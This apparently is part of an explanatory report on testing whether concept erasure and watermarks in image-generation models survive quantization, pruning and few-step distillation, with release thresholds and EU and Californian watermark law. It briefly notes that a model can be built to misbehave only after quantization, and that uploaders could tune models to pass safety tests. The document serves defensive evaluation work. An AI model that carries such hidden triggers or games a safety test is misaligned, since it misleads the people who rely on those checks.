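A label such as "4-bit" covers several formats. Sanyal and Chinchali choose among integer, NF4 and small floating-point formats, and newer formats in which each block of 32 values shares a scale. Their method can choose separately for each channel or layer, so a single 4-bit file may contain several formats. No developer can test every combination, but the following selection would cover the main ways people compress open image models.

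| Kind of version | What to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | One integer format and FP8 | Probably safe, but almost untested for concept erasure |
| 4 bits | NF4, NVFP4, a 4-bit GGUF file and one method that tunes its rounding on sample prompts | Common on home computers, with large differences between formats in chatbots |
| Below 4 bits | The smallest GGUF file that many people download | Largest rounding errors |
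| Pruned | Versions with about 80 and 55 percent of the original computation, before and after retraining | Retraining may restore the concept |
| Few-step | Each official student at its lowest and usual step counts | Higher unsafe rates than full-step models |
| Combined | A few-step student at 4 bits | Greater sensitivity to changes in the weights |

The last row deserves priority because people who want a fast model often want a small one too. Sanyal and Chinchali describe few-step models as especially hard to quantize because each step performs a much larger share of the image generation. Unstructured pruning can wait because users have little reason to choose it. Rath and Maliakkal found that it saved no storage or time on Apple computers.

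Testing six compressed formats takes a manageable amount of computing time. It requires 14 models, two for each format plus the two full-precision models that all six share. At 2,600 pictures per model, that comes to 36,400 pictures. If each picture takes 10 seconds, one graphics processor would need about 100 hours.

The developer must also test the exact file that people will download, because a model can be built to misbehave only after it is quantized. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) showed this with image classifiers.

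### When to block a release

Finding no significant change doesn't prove that the safeguard survived, because a small test can easily miss a real loss. It is better to set a limit on recovery in advance and release the compressed version only if the whole 95 percent interval for recovery lies below that limit.

A limit of 10 points would be practical for the example above. A version whose safeguard was undamaged by compression would nearly always pass, because its interval would extend about 5 points either side of the estimate. The version with an interval from 2 to 13 points would fail, although its estimated recovery was only 7.5 points. A limit of 5 points would require about 2,000 independent pictures per model to give an undamaged version an 80 percent chance of passing.

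Besides checking recovery, the developer should set a maximum unsafe rate for the full-precision release and apply it to every compressed version. Otherwise, with an original rate of 40 percent, a version with a recovery of 10 points could pass even though the protected model's rate had risen from 5 to 9 percent. For the most serious content, even one image that a person confirms as unsafe should stop the release until someone has investigated it. A version should also fail if compression damages it so much that the safety results can't be interpreted.

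Watermarks need a different rule. The developer could block a version if the share of pictures that pass the detection threshold falls by more than 5 percentage points, either with or without later edits such as cropping. Pictures from the compressed original have no watermark, so running the detector on them shows how often it raises a false alarm.

If six formats are tested and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26 percent. The remedy is to repeat a failed test with new prompts and noise. Trying new quantization settings until one version passes is a mistake unless that version also passes on prompts not used in the search.

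### Who should test other people's versions?

Volunteers make most of the compressed files, but they usually can't run the full comparison because companies that publish a protected model seldom publish the unprotected original. Releasing the original for testing would defeat the purpose of the safeguards. Volunteers can compare the protected model before and after compression, but they can't compress the original to use as a control. Research on models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an exception because the original is already public.

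The original developer is therefore best placed to test the common formats. It could publish the compressed original's unsafe rates for each format without releasing the model. Volunteers who use the same format and settings could then estimate recovery by testing only their own file. The developer could also test unusual formats on request.

Sites that host models could automate part of this work by running a fixed set of prompts through each uploaded version of a popular model and showing the resulting pictures on that version's page. They would need to keep some prompts private, since a published list would help people looking for prompts that get past the safeguards and uploaders who want to tune a model to pass the test. They would also have to pay for the computing, so they might test only files that reach a certain number of downloads.

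Developers who build an app or website on a compressed model should test the complete system, including its filters. In a hosted service, a filter can make up for a weakened erasure, so a good test result there is weak evidence of how the same model file will behave on a user's own computer, where the filter may be absent.

### What the law requires of watermarks

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of image-generating systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the requirement.

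The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The Commission defines robustness as accurate detection under varying conditions, including common alterations and adversarial attacks. The definition sets no minimum bit accuracy and does not mention quantization, pruning or distillation. But the duty applies to each system a provider places on the market, so a provider offering a compressed system can't rely only on tests of the full-precision version.

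Article 50 covers open-source systems that generate images, but not a model or other component published on its own. A volunteer who uploads only a quantized denoiser therefore probably has no duty to mark images, while a company that builds an image app around that file does. The company may rely on a watermark that the model's developer added, but it remains responsible for showing that its system complies, so it has good reason to check whether the watermark survived quantization.

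A company that modifies an existing system and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. The Commission lists new training data as one such modification, which seems to cover retraining after pruning. It is less clear whether quantization alone is enough. Sites that only distribute AI-generated pictures have no duty under the Act to preserve the marks, though the Commission strongly encourages it. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two is the maximum.

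A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, gives providers one way to show that they comply. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally requires several layers of marking. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* says this is because no single technique yet meets all four legal requirements. Signatories must also forbid users from deliberately removing metadata, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body. Metadata is stored in the picture file, not in the model, so different software can omit it even if the weights are unchanged.

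The first draft of the code addressed open models more directly. It suggested that developers build marks into the models' weights during training, according to the law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). This would make it easier for others to comply, but only if the marks survive any changes they make to the weights.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, sets a stricter standard for durability. Providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users or visitors must make their hidden marks "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. A 2025 amendment set the starting date as 2 August 2026.

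Under the Californian law, a provider that licenses its system must also require the licensee to preserve the system's ability to add the hidden mark. If the provider learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer add the mark, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This rule could cover a quantized version that has lost its watermark, or a version with a replacement decoder that adds no mark.

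The amendment extends the law to sites that offer generative systems for download. From 1 January 2027, these sites may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add the required marks. The word "knowingly" limits the duty, since a site that never tests compressed files may not know which ones no longer add a watermark. Large online platforms, which distribute images rather than models, must not knowingly strip standard provenance data from those images, as far as technically feasible.

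### What developers report today

The marking rules don't require developers to publish tests of concept erasure in compressed models, and Black Forest Labs' release tests for FLUX.2 left out the quantized versions.

A useful model card would list the exact file tested, the quantization method, the sample data, the sampler and the number of steps. It would also give the four unsafe rates with their margins of error, the number of prompts that changed in each direction, and the share of pictures in which the watermark remained detectable. A developer who tested only the full-precision model should state this on the card next to the links to the compressed versions, where people downloading them would see it.
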